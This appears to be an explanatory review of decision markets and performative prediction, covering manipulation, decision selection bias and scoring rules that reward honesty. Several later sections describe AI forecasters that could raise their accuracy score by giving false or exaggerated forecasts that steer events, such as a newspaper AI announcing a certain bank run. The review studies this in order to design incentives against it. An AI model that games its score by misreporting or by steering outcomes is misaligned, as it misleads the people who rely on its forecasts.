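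For the same reason, advisers with nothing to add still get paid. If everyone already knows that A has a 0.5 chance of success, an adviser who repeats this expects to earn 0.25 under Othman and Sandholm's payment. A hundred such advisers would expect to earn 25 in total. A market scoring rule would pay them nothing, because none of them improved the forecast.

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest paying each adviser according to how useful their evidence is expected to be before anyone sees it. In the example, the test raises the decision maker's average chance of success from 0.375 to 0.5, so it is worth 0.125. The decision maker could give the adviser shares in proportion to that value. The number of shares could also depend on what the other advisers know, in which case a second adviser who ran the same test would get few or none. The decision maker has to judge the value of each adviser's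 information in advance, which the organizer of a prediction market doesn't have to do.

#### When one adviser can't affect the choice

Oesterheld and Conitzer's Example 6 shows how a decision maker can do better when the information isn't generic. The first adviser learns which action is best half the time and otherwise learns nothing. The second adviser always knows the outcome probabilities for every action.

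If the first adviser recommends an action, the decision maker always follows the recommendation, pays the first adviser a share, and scores the second adviser's forecast for that action by the Brier rule. If the first adviser has no recommendation, the decision maker follows the second adviser and pays them by a proper decision scoring rule.

The Brier rule is safe in the first case because the second adviser can't change which action the decision maker takes. The decision maker therefore gets the best action and strictly rewards a full forecast of its outcome. No payment to a single adviser can achieve both. An organization could imitate this by separating the people who recommend an action from those who forecast its results, provided the forecasts can't change the choice.

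Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that their generic condition is also extreme, since experts can usually rule out some absurd claims about the available actions, but they consider it a useful model. It is a better fit for a committee whose members can all overturn one another's conclusions than for one with a fixed division of expertise.

### Do traders share what they know?

A market can reward honesty in each trade and still fail to collect everyone's information, because a trader who expects to trade again can gain by misleading the others first and correcting their mistake later.

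Suppose an ordinary prediction market has a price of 0.5, and a trader knows that the event's true chance is 0.7. Under the Brier rule, the trader would earn 0.08 on average by raising the price to 0.7 immediately. The trader could instead lower the price to 0.3, at an average loss of 0.24. If a second trader mistakes this for evidence against the event and lowers the price to 0.2, the first trader can then raise it to 0.7 and earn 0.50 on average. The first trader's total is then 0.26, which is 0.18 more than an immediate correction would earn, and the second trader loses that 0.18 on average. But if the second trader recognizes the bluff and raises the price to 0.7, the first trader is left with the average loss of 0.24.

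Rational traders would allow for bluffs like this. Chen and colleagues (2011) report that earlier work found conditions under which prediction markets with such traders still pool all their information, either after finitely many rounds or in the limit. Grainger and colleagues review related results for simpler traders who bid their current beliefs. In one such model, if each trader's information is independent and identically distributed, the price converges to the forecast the traders would reach by sharing all their information. Some researchers also argue that in a large market, each trader has too little influence on the price for elaborate bluffing to be worthwhile.

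Chen and colleagues prove that, for traders who care only about their average pay, any strictly proper decision market is equivalent to a set of ordinary prediction markets. This lets us apply the results about information pooling to the weighted, randomized market. The equivalence doesn't cover Hanson's original design, where a trader's expected score for a forecast can keep changing until the market closes. For example, the trader who lowered solar to 1/3 doesn't know whether that correction will earn anything until the last person has traded on wind.

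Other models assume that the market works well in this respect. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) defines an "efficient markets assumption", under which the last participant knows and believes the true expected effects of every option, given all the available information. A manipulator then does best by participating last. The assumption makes the analysis possible, but we still need a theory of forward-looking traders to determine whether they would reveal enough information for anyone to know these effects.

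Oesterheld and Conitzer consider only schemes that guarantee the best action given everyone's evidence, and they note that designers of decision markets may not be aiming for that. A market that traders can sometimes manipulate could still lead to better decisions than the committee it replaces.

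## How have decision markets done in practice, and what do their prices mean?

Decision market prices can mislead even if nobody tries to manipulate them. Suppose a company's board will choose between projects A and B after reading a private audit of A. Traders know how the board decides but won't see the audit.

| Audit of A | Probability | A's chance of success | B's chance of success | Board's choice |
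|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | A |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | B |

A's average chance of success is 0.6, but a share that pays $1 if A succeeds will trade at $0.80. Traders get their money back unless the board picks A, which happens only after a good audit, when A's chance of success is 0.8. If the share cost $0.60, traders would gain 20 cents on average whenever the board picked A and lose nothing otherwise, so they would keep buying until the price reached $0.80.

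The $0.80 price is an accurate forecast, because A will succeed in 80% of the cases in which this board picks it. But it overstates A's chance of success if A is picked without the audit. If shareholders saw A at $0.80 and B at $0.70 and ordered the board to commit to A immediately, their chance of success would be 0.6. Committing to B would give them 0.7, and letting the board read the audit would give them 0.75.

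Statisticians write P(success | A) for the chance of success given that the board picks A, and P(success | do(A)) for the chance if something outside the situation made the board pick it. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that taking vitamin D might reduce the risk of death a little. A market on whether someone will die, conditional on high vitamin D, would have a low price even if the vitamin did nothing.

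Hidden information can also make a price too low. Dynomight imagines that replacing Elon Musk as Tesla's chief executive would slightly help the company, but that traders don't know whether the chair, Robyn Denholm, hates him. If she fired him, traders would take it as evidence of a vendetta and expect her to do further damage, so the share price conditional on firing him would be lower.

When a decision maker picks whichever option its private information favors, both prices tend to be too high, because each option gets picked in the cases that suit it. The prices rank the options wrongly only if one price is inflated much more than the other. In the audit example, A's price is inflated by 0.2 and B's isn't inflated, because the board learns nothing about B.

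Hanson has discussed this problem, which he calls decision selection bias, since 1999. In *Decision Selection Bias*, a blog post, he constructs a worst case in which traders' best information favors dismissing a chief executive but market prices favor keeping him. After plotting many other cases, he concludes that the problem is rare. Whether it is rare in practice depends on how much real decision makers know that traders don't, which his diagrams don't measure.

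### What if the market itself decides?

The difficulty can remain even if the decision maker has no private information and just follows the prices. Dynomight shows this with an example of two coins. Coin A has a 60% chance of heads. Coin B is a trick coin that gives the same result on every flip, and there is a 59% chance that this result is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. The organizer will flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per share if it lands heads, and cancel all bets on the other coin.

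Coin A is slightly better. But if traders expect to learn what kind of coin B is before the market closes, they will pay far more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise to almost $1, and the organizer will flip it and pay out. If B always lands tails, its price will collapse, and the organizer will flip A and refund everyone who bought B. Someone who pays 90 cents for a share in B therefore either gains 10 cents or gets their money back.

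Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, ran this market, in which B's nature came out 24 hours before the close. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, a post from the site's newsletter, B's price soon reached 90%. Another user opened derivative markets to try to correct the price, but the gap remained.

The high price would not have led to a bad decision, because by the close everyone would know which coin was better. Dynomight acknowledged this and proposed a different timetable. Each day, the organizer draws a number from 1 to 30. If it is 1, the market closes at once. If it is 2, the organizer reveals what kind of coin B is. Otherwise, nothing happens that day. The close and the reveal are then equally likely to come first.

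Under these rules, the organizer flips B if the market closes before the reveal, or if the reveal shows that B always lands heads. A bet on B therefore stands with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.795. The probability that it stands and pays is 0.59, so a share is worth 0.59 / 0.795, or about $0.74. If the market closes first, the organizer flips the worse coin, which here lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point. But by the same arithmetic, any trick coin with more than a 43% chance of landing heads would have a higher price than coin A.

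Hanson's reply on Overcoming Bias agrees that both timetables produce prices too badly biased to take at face value. He attributes the bias to information that appears after traders set a price but before someone decides, and he thinks practical decision markets can avoid that order of events. A commenter on Dynomight's essay adds that the argument for overbidding fails for a trader whose own purchase would settle the decision. If your purchase puts B ahead just before the market closes, and nobody is about to learn anything more, you can't expect a refund if B turns out to be bad, so you should pay no more than B is worth on average.

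The Manifold newsletter objects that the coin example is artificial because traders know the exact odds, the secret comes out before the decision, and the market settles its own question. The exact odds don't matter much, since the bias appears whenever traders expect to learn something important about one option. News also often arrives before real decisions, such as when a company receives an audit or sales figures.

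Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can fix the problem if the organizer cancels all bets whenever the final price is below some threshold. Like Ann and Ben, who disagreed only about the rejected project, two traders may agree about what happens when the bets stand and disagree only about what happens when the organizer cancels them. Any formula then gives both traders the same expected payment, so they bid the same amount even though they disagree about the option's average value. The proof doesn't cover organizers who sometimes go ahead despite a low price.

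Dynomight asked Hanson whether prices converge to the causal probability. Hanson answered that they converge to whichever estimate wins bets, and that decision makers should use that estimate. This is right if the decision maker acts under the conditions in which the bets stand. For example, a board that has just read a good audit should use 0.8, but shareholders who want to commit to A beforehand should not.

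Part of this dispute is about decision theory. Dynomight lists earlier statements of the same point, including Oesterheld's 2017 post "Futarchy implements evidential decision theory". Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, while causal decision theory recommends the action expected to cause the best outcome. They can disagree when an action is evidence of something it doesn't cause, as in the story about Denholm. *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, describes an election in which a society that follows such a market makes the wrong choice by the standard of causal decision theory.

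Opinions differ widely on how serious the flaw is. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* describes it as enough to cripple futarchy by itself, while Hanson calls it minor. Dynomight wants more conditional markets but thinks decision makers should treat their prices like observational statistics, as one piece of evidence to read skeptically.

### What the remedies cost

One of Hanson's remedies is to get the decision maker's information into the prices before the decision. The board could publish the audit, but then the board's competitors, as well as traders, would know which of A's two values applied.

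Alternatively, the board could keep the audit private and let directors trade. This works better for good news than for bad. If the board follows the prices and A is trading below B, a director who has seen a good audit can profit by buying A until its price rises above B's. But if A is trading above B, a director who has seen a bad audit earns nothing by pushing A's price below B's, because the board then picks B, which cancels the director's sale of A. Directors who trade also gain a personal stake in a decision they help to make.

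Hanson also recommends a clear decision time. The organizer would measure prices over a short, announced period just before the decision, and pay more for information shortly before that period begins, so that no news arrives during it. If the board decided before the audit, A would trade at $0.60 and B at $0.70, and both prices would be correct. But without the audit's findings, the board's chance of success would fall from 0.75 to 0.70.

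If the right moment to decide is uncertain, Hanson suggests opening a new market before each possible decision time, with "wait" as one of the options. In the coin example, traders could then value the chance to learn more. If the decision maker were certain to learn B's nature before the flip, waiting would give a 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.6 = 0.836 chance of heads, compared with 0.6 for flipping A immediately.

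However, a clear decision time also makes it easier for the last trader to understate the value of the better option. An unpredictable closing time would make that riskier for the trader, but it can bring back selection bias, as Dynomight's second timetable shows.

The remaining remedy is to randomize. In Hanson's version, the decision maker rolls two dice and, if both show 1, flips a coin to choose the policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the dice show two 1s and the coin picks a given option. The audit doesn't affect the coin flip, so A trades at $0.60. The coin is used in only one decision in 36, which lowers the board's average chance of success by less than 0.003. The effect on traders is much larger. A bet on either option stands only once in 72 decisions, so stakes would have to be 72 times as large to give traders the same expected profit.

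Dividing payments by the probability of each action, as in the randomized markets described earlier, also removes selection bias. This works only if the board divides by the probability it used after seeing the audit, not by an average over good and bad audits.

Hanson proposes a less risky scheme, in which organizations that use decision markets to judge proposed changes reject at random about 5% of those they would otherwise accept. Failing to make a good change is usually less dangerous than making a bad one. He expects this to produce good estimates of what happens without a change, though the estimates for adopted changes could still be biased. A commenter on *Decision Selection Bias* asks whether traders would need to bet specifically on random rejections. They probably would, because if an organization would normally accept half of all proposals, random rejections would make up only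 about 5% of all rejections, too few to move the price much.

### Experiments with urns and games

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people manipulate such markets when they have no outside interest in the decision. A decision maker had to draw a ball from one of two urns and wanted a black one. Each urn held 100 balls, either 32 or 68 of them black. The traders knew the contents, but the decision maker saw only the prices in two markets, one per urn. An automated market maker set the prices using the logarithmic rule.

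The traders were workers from the online labor market Mechanical Turk, who each played eight rounds. Teschner and colleagues first tested candidates on the rules and excluded nearly half of them for making mistakes. In the first experiment, each trader dealt only with the market maker, under one of four decision rules:

- draw from the urn with the higher price;
- draw from either urn, with a better chance for the one with the higher price;
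- choose an urn by an even draw, regardless of the prices;
- draw from both urns.

Under the highest-price rule, a lone trader can profit by pushing down the better option's price, as in the solar and wind example. Suppose the good urn's price is correct at 0.68, but the bad urn's is 0.60 when it should be 0.32. The trader profits from correcting the bad urn's price only if they also push the good urn's price below 0.32.

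Teschner and colleagues found manipulation when a trader was alone, could move prices far enough, and expected the decision to follow the prices closely. In a second experiment they told participants that one other trader was present, and the manipulation disappeared. The probabilistic rule didn't reduce manipulation in their data, and it led to more wrong decisions than the highest-price rule. They conclude that manipulation may not be a substantial problem in practice, and that decision makers do better to follow the prices when it isn't.

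The result fits part of the theory. A lone trader is always the last to trade, so nobody can undo a lie about the better urn. A rival, if there is one, may restore the price and profit from doing so. But Othman and Sandholm's theorem also covers traders who overprice the worse option. Nobody has a financial reason to correct that overpricing, and the experiment is more surprising on this point.

The stakes were low, though. Sessions lasted about 15 minutes and paid around $2.50, with a standard deviation of roughly 50 cents, so a lie in a single round can't have been worth much. People with eight rounds of practice may also miss opportunities that professionals would find. Wang and Pfeiffer's simulated agents, which learned by trial and error, did begin to manipulate under a deterministic rule. Unless the experimenters also divided payments by the chance of each draw, there is little theoretical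 reason to expect randomizing to help, so the finding about the probabilistic rule is weak evidence about properly weighted markets.

Manifold's users used a decision market to play a best-of-seven match of rock paper scissors against a user called Tumbles. Before each round, Tumbles secretly committed to a move. Other users then traded on three options, and Manifold played the one with the highest price. Tumbles could also trade, except in the last 12 hours of a round. Manifold won 4–3.

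The match wasn't a meaningful test, and the newsletter doesn't present it as one. A team that picked its moves at random would win such a match half the time. The match also provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of the prices, because shares in every chosen move paid out according to whether Manifold won the whole match. The seven decisions therefore produced only one result to compare with the forecasts.

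### Markets that make real decisions

MetaDAO, a project on the Solana blockchain, uses decision markets to govern itself and sells the same service to other crypto projects, including Drift, Jito and Sanctum. According to Bankless' *The beauty of futarchy*, anyone can pay a small fee to propose a plan, such as creating 10% more tokens to fund marketing. Traders deposit USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, and receive PASS and FAIL tokens. They trade PASS tokens to bet that the plan would raise the price of the project's token, and FAIL tokens to bet that it would lower it.

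Even a complete record of such decisions couldn't show directly whether the markets chose well. If a plan passes, nobody learns what the token would have been worth without it, and the token's price also moves with the rest of the crypto market. Randomly rejecting some successful proposals, as Hanson suggests, would provide a comparison. But a hundred successful proposals would yield only about five random rejections, too few to detect a modest benefit when prices are this volatile.

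Letting anyone propose a plan creates another weakness. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how someone proposing a plan could make PASS tokens trade above FAIL tokens without adding a corresponding amount of value. It concludes that a robust market of this kind can't run entirely without human reviewers. The attacks are hypothetical, and the attacker wants a particular plan to pass, unlike Othman and Sandholm's manipulator, who doesn't care which option wins.

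Delay can also keep traders from correcting prices in real decision markets. Suppose a share costs $0.50, a trader thinks it is worth $0.55, and there is an even chance that the organizer will cancel the bet and refund the money. The trader expects a return of 5%. If the market ties up the money for two years, a savings account at 4% a year pays more.

### How long can a false price last?

Both traders in the urn experiment knew the truth, but most real traders don't, so they may take a manipulator's bet as a sign that someone knows more than they do. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, measured how long such a bet affects the price. They studied 817 Manifold markets, none of which was used to make decisions. In each, they either did nothing or placed a bet large enough to move the price by five percentage points, up or down at random.

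Other traders partly reversed these changes, quickly in the first week and then more slowly, but the effects were still visible after 60 days. The effects faded more in markets with more traders, and in markets where another site offered its own estimate of the same probability. A decision market about one company's internal choice may have few traders and no outside estimate. A manipulator there also needs the false price to last only until the company decides.

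With enough money at stake, traders do find ways to exploit a closing time. Dai, Jia and Yu (2026), in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, studied Polymarket contracts that paid $1 if the price of Bitcoin rose over five minutes. No decisions depended on these markets either. Traders who held the contracts seem to have bought or sold Bitcoin in the last ten seconds, moving its price just enough to win. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contracts on an average price, which it soon calculated over the final 60 seconds, and the bursts of late orders largely disappeared. The 921 accounts that Dai and colleagues identified as likely manipulators made $7.4 million from the affected contracts in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after. Some decline was likely anyway, because the accounts were picked for their high earlier profits.

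A decision maker who reads prices at a single moment gives traders a similar opportunity. Averaging prices over a longer period would make it more expensive to move the measured price with late trades, but it would also leave more time for news to arrive during the measurement, which Hanson wants to avoid.

Manipulation can also affect decisions by changing how decision makers use the prices. In the laboratory experiments reported in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspecting manipulation made managers trust the market less and choose worse policies even when nobody was manipulating it.

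## Can advisers be scored on accuracy alone if their forecasts influence events?

A trader who pushes up a price in a decision market changes what the decision maker does. Forecasts can also change events without a market or a decision rule, because people hear them and react. *Correct Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules in Performative Prediction* (Boeken, 2026) gives the examples of a Covid-19 forecast that triggers a lockdown and a traffic forecast that sends drivers onto other roads. Machine-learning researchers call this performative prediction. An adviser paid for accuracy can then raise its score by making the event easier to predict, as well as by forecasting better.

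### Forecasts that stay accurate once announced

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper announces a chance p, the true chance becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

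A forecast is a fixed point if it is still accurate once announced, which means f(p) = p. In this example, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are fixed points. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on such forecasts. The table shows what the AI earns under the Brier rule.

| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier score |
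|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.081 | 0.838 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.820 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.892 |

The AI earns the most by announcing that a run is certain. This forecast is false, and it makes a run more likely than any other announcement would.

A much weaker influence can also let a dishonest forecast score higher than an honest one. Suppose that 0.7 is the only fixed point and that a quarter of any change in the forecast carries over to the event's probability, so f(p) = 0.7 + 0.25(p − 0.7). Announcing 0.7 gives the usual expected score of 0.58. Announcing 0.8 raises the true probability to 0.725 and gives an expected score of 0.59.

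Misstating a forecast by a small amount d lowers the adviser's expected score by an amount proportional to d². But the misstatement also influences the event, and making the event more predictable raises the expected score by an amount proportional to d. When d is small, the gain exceeds the loss. The adviser therefore benefits from at least a slight exaggeration, unless its forecast has no influence or the curve of honest scores is flat at the fixed point, as the Brier curve is at 0.5. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule has this defect for some events, even events with a single fixed point. They also show that if an event responds to forecasts in a smooth but randomly chosen way, the highest-scoring report is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside reports that give some outcome a probability of zero.

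### How large the error can be

For a yes-or-no event, calculus gives the size of the error. If the adviser's best report p lies strictly between 0 and 1, then

p − f(p) = f′(p) × G′(p) / G″(p)

Here f′ measures the forecast's influence, G is the curve of honest scores, G′ is its slope and G″ is the slope's rate of change. For the Brier rule, the ratio G′/G″ is p − 0.5, so the adviser who announces 0.8 is off by 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a similar expression limits the error for any number of outcomes.

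The decision maker has little control over f′ but can choose G. If G(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error as small as desired. With K = 50, an adviser whose influence is one half misstates the chance by 0.01. Oesterheld and colleagues use this approach to show that, with two outcomes and limited influence, a scoring rule can bring the adviser's best report arbitrarily close to accurate.

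Such a rule is hard to use because its penalties for misstatements are extremely uneven. With K = 50, it penalizes a given misstatement about 4,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2. An AI trained on this score could become careless about chances near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a strong guarantee has this defect.

The exponential curve also rises with p, so if there are several fixed points, the adviser prefers the one where the event is most likely. The newspaper could use a falling curve to favor the fixed point with a 10% chance of a bank run. But it would then have to decide that runs are bad, and the Brier rule was attractive because it required no such judgment.

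With three or more outcomes, no scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. When the forecast's influence is small, even the best rule allows an error at least proportional to that influence.

To see how large the errors might be, Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 1,000 random worlds with five outcomes, in which the true probabilities were a linear function of the forecast. In the 948 runs that finished, the forecast with the highest expected Brier score was an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. A quarter of these forecasts were off by more than 0.138. But forecasts had a lot of influence in these worlds. In an average run, changing the forecast could shift the true probabilities by up to about 56% as much as the forecast changed.

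All of this concerns an adviser that takes its own influence into account. A model that only learns from past outcomes may not do so. Suppose a model announces 0.9 in the earlier example with a fixed point at 0.7. The event then happens 75% of the time, and the trainer refits the model to that frequency. Announcing 0.75 leads to a frequency of 0.7125, and further refitting brings the forecast ever closer to 0.7. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, under suitable conditions, repeated training of this kind leads to fixed points. Prediction markets also come close to fixed points if each trader has little weight. (Schitter and Abriola (2025) model such markets as a game and study how far players' best forecasts can differ from the event's true probability.)

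In the bank example, repeated refitting would lead to a forecast of 0.1 if the first forecast was below 0.6, and to 0.9 if it was above. The depositors could still end up with the worse of these two forecasts, but not because it would earn the model a better score.

### Fining advisers for false forecasts

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an auditor who may catch an adviser misreporting and is more likely to catch large misstatements than small ones. In the example with a fixed point at 0.7, if the expected fine in Brier points equals the square of the misstatement, the adviser's best report falls from 0.8 to 0.75. A fine nine times as large lowers the best report to 0.71.

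No finite fine reduces it to 0.7, because the expected fine for a small enough misstatement is smaller than the gain. Chan proposes dropping the accuracy score, paying the adviser a flat salary and keeping the fine. The adviser can then only lose by misreporting, so honesty is its best choice.

Chan also considers events that become less predictable after a confident forecast. For example, if a forecaster says a candidate is almost certain to win, some of the candidate's supporters may not bother to vote. In Chan's model, if a candidate has a 0.9 chance of winning, announcing that forecast lowers the chance to 0.644. Chan still counts 0.9 as the honest report, although the announcement makes it inaccurate. This standard of honesty differs from the fixed points of Oesterheld and colleagues and would be a poor one for readers who want to know what will happen.

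The fines require an auditor who can tell how far a forecast was from the truth, and a decision maker with such an auditor may not need the forecast. Chan acknowledges that an inaccurate forecast can look as plausible as an accurate one, and that it is unclear how to fine an AI system.

### Asking for a forecast for each response

Sometimes no forecast can be accurate once announced. Hudson describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients with a forecast risk of death above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. So a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and a forecast of 70% or less leaves it at 90%. An adviser paid for accuracy would forecast exactly 70%, the closest it can get to 90% without triggering the extra care, and the patient would face the 90% risk.

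The unit could instead ask for a separate forecast for each treatment. The answers, 90% and 20%, are accurate whatever the unit then does. Asking for a forecast for each response stops a forecast from affecting its own accuracy, provided the forecast can influence the outcome only through that response. Boeken and colleagues prove that if we know only which variables can affect which others, we can be sure that an accurate forecast exists only if the stated response blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

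In practice, the decision maker has to describe its options in enough detail that a forecast can't change how it carries them out. Hudson gives the example of a diner who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but doesn't say what they would order. A pessimistic forecast for one restaurant could make the diner order a cheap dish there. Listing every dish at every restaurant would prevent this, but the list would be very long. Hudson shows that a decision maker can search such a list by repeatedly splitting it in half and asking what would happen if the search continued in each half. Searching 1,000 options this way takes about ten comparisons.

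But asking for several forecasts lets the adviser steer the choice, as in the example of projects A and B. In the hospital, the adviser can truthfully forecast a 90% risk without extra care and falsely forecast a 95% risk with it. The unit then withholds the extra care, and the adviser gets an expected Brier score of 0.82 instead of the 0.68 it would get for honest forecasts.

Boeken and colleagues prove that the ordinary rules fail even worse if we assume nothing about how people respond to forecasts. People might respond to every accurate forecast by choosing the option that is harder to predict, and the adviser would then gain by misstating even the forecast for the chosen option. One of their remedies is to pay the adviser a share plus a small accuracy bonus, as in the earlier product launch example. They show this bonus is completely safe if the decision maker knows a minimum difference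 in expected utility between any two actions and keeps the bonus below it.

Their other remedy corrects the score for how unpredictable the outcome was. Such a correction backfires if it relies on the adviser's own forecast, as an earlier section showed. Boeken and colleagues estimate the unpredictability from the outcomes instead. Suppose the decision maker takes the same action in n similar cases after a single forecast p, and a fraction r of them succeed. The adviser then owes

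(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1)

On average, the second term cancels the error due to chance. If the adviser forecasts 0.5 and six of ten projects succeed, it owes 0.01 − 0.027 = −0.017, so it receives 0.017. On average, an honest adviser owes nothing, whichever project the decision maker chooses, while an adviser who is off by 0.1 owes 0.01. The adviser no longer gains by steering the money to B, though it doesn't gain by recommending A either. This method could work for a hospital with many similar patients but not for a firm making a single decision.

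### Paying advisers for being more accurate than their rivals

Hudson's solution works for a single decision but needs at least two advisers. Each adviser forecasts the outcome of every action. After the decision maker acts and sees the outcome, each adviser earns the accuracy score of its forecast for the action taken, minus the average score of its rivals:

payment to adviser i = s(pᵢ, outcome) − average of s(pⱼ, outcome) over all rivals j

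The function s is any symmetric, strictly proper rule, such as the Brier rule. The payments always add up to zero, so Hudson calls this a zero-sum scoring rule.

The decision maker also needs a way to choose when the advisers disagree. Hudson's main proposal is to use the most favorable forecast that any adviser gives for each action, then take the action that looks best. He calls this the optimistic-max rule. (The published version of the paper uses the name ISA-max, where ISA stands for "independent from suboptimal alternatives".)

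Suppose Ann and Ben both know that project A has a 0.5 chance of success and project B a 0.25 chance. If both forecast honestly, each has an expected Brier score of 0.5 when A gets the money and 0.625 when B does. The difference between their scores is zero in both cases, so neither gains from moving the money to B, the more predictable project.

The next table shows what Ben can expect from different reports if Ann is honest.

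| Ben's forecast for A | Ben's forecast for B | Project funded | Ben's Brier score | Ann's Brier score | Ben's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.25 | A | 0.320 | 0.500 | −0.180 |
| 0.50 | 0.51 | B | 0.490 | 0.625 | −0.135 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |

The second row shows the lie that was profitable for a single adviser. Ben now loses 0.18 by telling it, and it no longer changes the choice because the decision maker uses Ann's forecast of 0.5 for A. Ben can still get B funded by exaggerating its chance, but he loses money because Ann's forecast for B is more accurate.

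### Why every equilibrium leads to the best action

The table covers only the case in which Ann is honest. Hudson's Theorem 2 covers every equilibrium for two or more advisers who all know the true probabilities. In each one, the decision maker takes the best action and every adviser forecasts its outcome accurately. With projects A and B, the proof goes as follows:

1. In equilibrium, every adviser expects exactly zero. An honest adviser's forecast for the chosen action is at least as accurate as any rival's, so an adviser can always expect zero or more by telling the truth. Since the payments add up to zero, nobody can expect more than zero unless somebody else expects less.
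2. Nobody forecasts a chance above 0.5 for either project. If someone did, the decision maker would fund a project with an inflated forecast. Suppose Ben gave the highest forecast for that project. Ann could then forecast it accurately without changing the choice, because the decision maker uses Ben's higher number. She would expect to earn more than zero, which step 1 rules out.
3. Nobody forecasts a chance below 0.5 for A. If Ben did, Ann could forecast 0.5. By step 2, no forecast would be higher, so the decision maker would fund A. Ann would again expect more than zero, because her forecast would be more accurate than Ben's.
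4. Everyone therefore forecasts 0.5 for A, and the decision maker funds it.

Step 3 is also why Ann and Ben can't rely on each other to stick to a shared lie. If both forecast 0.2 for A, the decision maker funds B and both expect to earn zero. But either could forecast 0.5 for A instead and expect to earn 0.18 at the other's expense.

The advisers have no reason to lie about the rejected project, but they don't have to describe it accurately either. A large enough lie is risky, though, because a rival may profit by getting that project chosen. Suppose Ben claims that B has no chance of success. To get B funded, Ann would have to forecast slightly more than 0.5. Ann wouldn't gain from this under the Brier rule, because her forecast would be slightly further from 0.25 than Ben's. She would gain under the logarithmic rule, because Ben would owe an infinite amount if B succeeded.

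Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can meet this standard only if it is zero-sum. In the published version, the standard includes a strict reward for an accurate forecast of whichever action the decision maker takes. He concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident in AI systems, and that developers would have to build them in.

The same comparison between rivals can work for a single announced forecast, such as the one about the bank. Suppose Ann's forecast p is published and Ben, after seeing it, privately submits his own. Ben's best report is f(p), the true chance given her announcement, so Ann expects to lose money unless p is a fixed point. She would no longer announce that a run is certain. But she would expect zero from either fixed point, 0.1 or 0.9, so she would have no reason to choose the one better for depositors.

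### Other ways to combine the forecasts

A decision maker who acts on the most favorable forecast ignores any adviser who warns of trouble. Hudson acknowledges that a decision maker may be unwilling to discard half of the information when two advisers disagree, and considers averaging their forecasts instead.

Averaging the forecasts gives a pessimist more power over the decision. If Ben forecasts 0 for A and 0.26 for B while Ann is honest, the averages are 0.25 and 0.255, so the decision maker funds B. Ann can then lower her forecast for B to 0.2, which makes the decision maker fund A. She expects to earn 0.5, because her forecast for A is accurate and Ben's is far off. Ben's report therefore can't be part of an equilibrium in which B gets funded.

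Hudson proves that averaging works for two advisers if the decision maker's preferences satisfy the independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, never changes which of the two is better. Anyone who maximizes expected utility satisfies it. With three or more advisers, one honest adviser may be unable to outweigh several pessimists. The result then requires either a strong equilibrium, in which no group of advisers can gain by changing their reports together, or a decision maker who occasionally leaves a randomly selected adviser out of the average.

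The decision maker can also pick one adviser at random and take the action that this adviser rates highest. This method doesn't require the independence axiom, and in equilibrium it always leads to the best action.

Another rule strictly rewards honesty about every action, including the rejected ones. The decision maker takes an action the advisers disagree about, if there is one, and otherwise takes the action that looks best. Any adviser who gives a false forecast then risks a loss. But as Hudson points out, real advisers nearly always disagree slightly about something, and the decision maker would then have to take an action for reasons unrelated to its quality.

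A more practical way to get information about rejected actions is to choose at random among the acceptable ones. If the way the decision maker assigns the probabilities meets certain conditions, every adviser in equilibrium gives an accurate forecast for each action that has some chance of being taken. Unlike Chen and colleagues' method, this approach lets the decision maker rule out disastrous actions and still get honest forecasts for the rest, and it doesn't require dividing any scores by small probabilities.

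### Experiments with a simulated decision maker

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring on small neural networks. Each decision had eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. Another network with random settings determined the true probabilities. A simulated decision maker with randomly generated preferences chose among the actions at random, giving those that looked better a higher probability.

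The networks trained on the logarithmic score. Hudson deliberately let the training process take into account how a change in the forecasts would affect the decision, which gave the networks a reason to steer it. He compared three types of training:

- training on the accuracy score alone;
- zero-sum training against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts;
- zero-sum training between two slightly different forecasts from the same network, produced by randomly switching off some of its parts.

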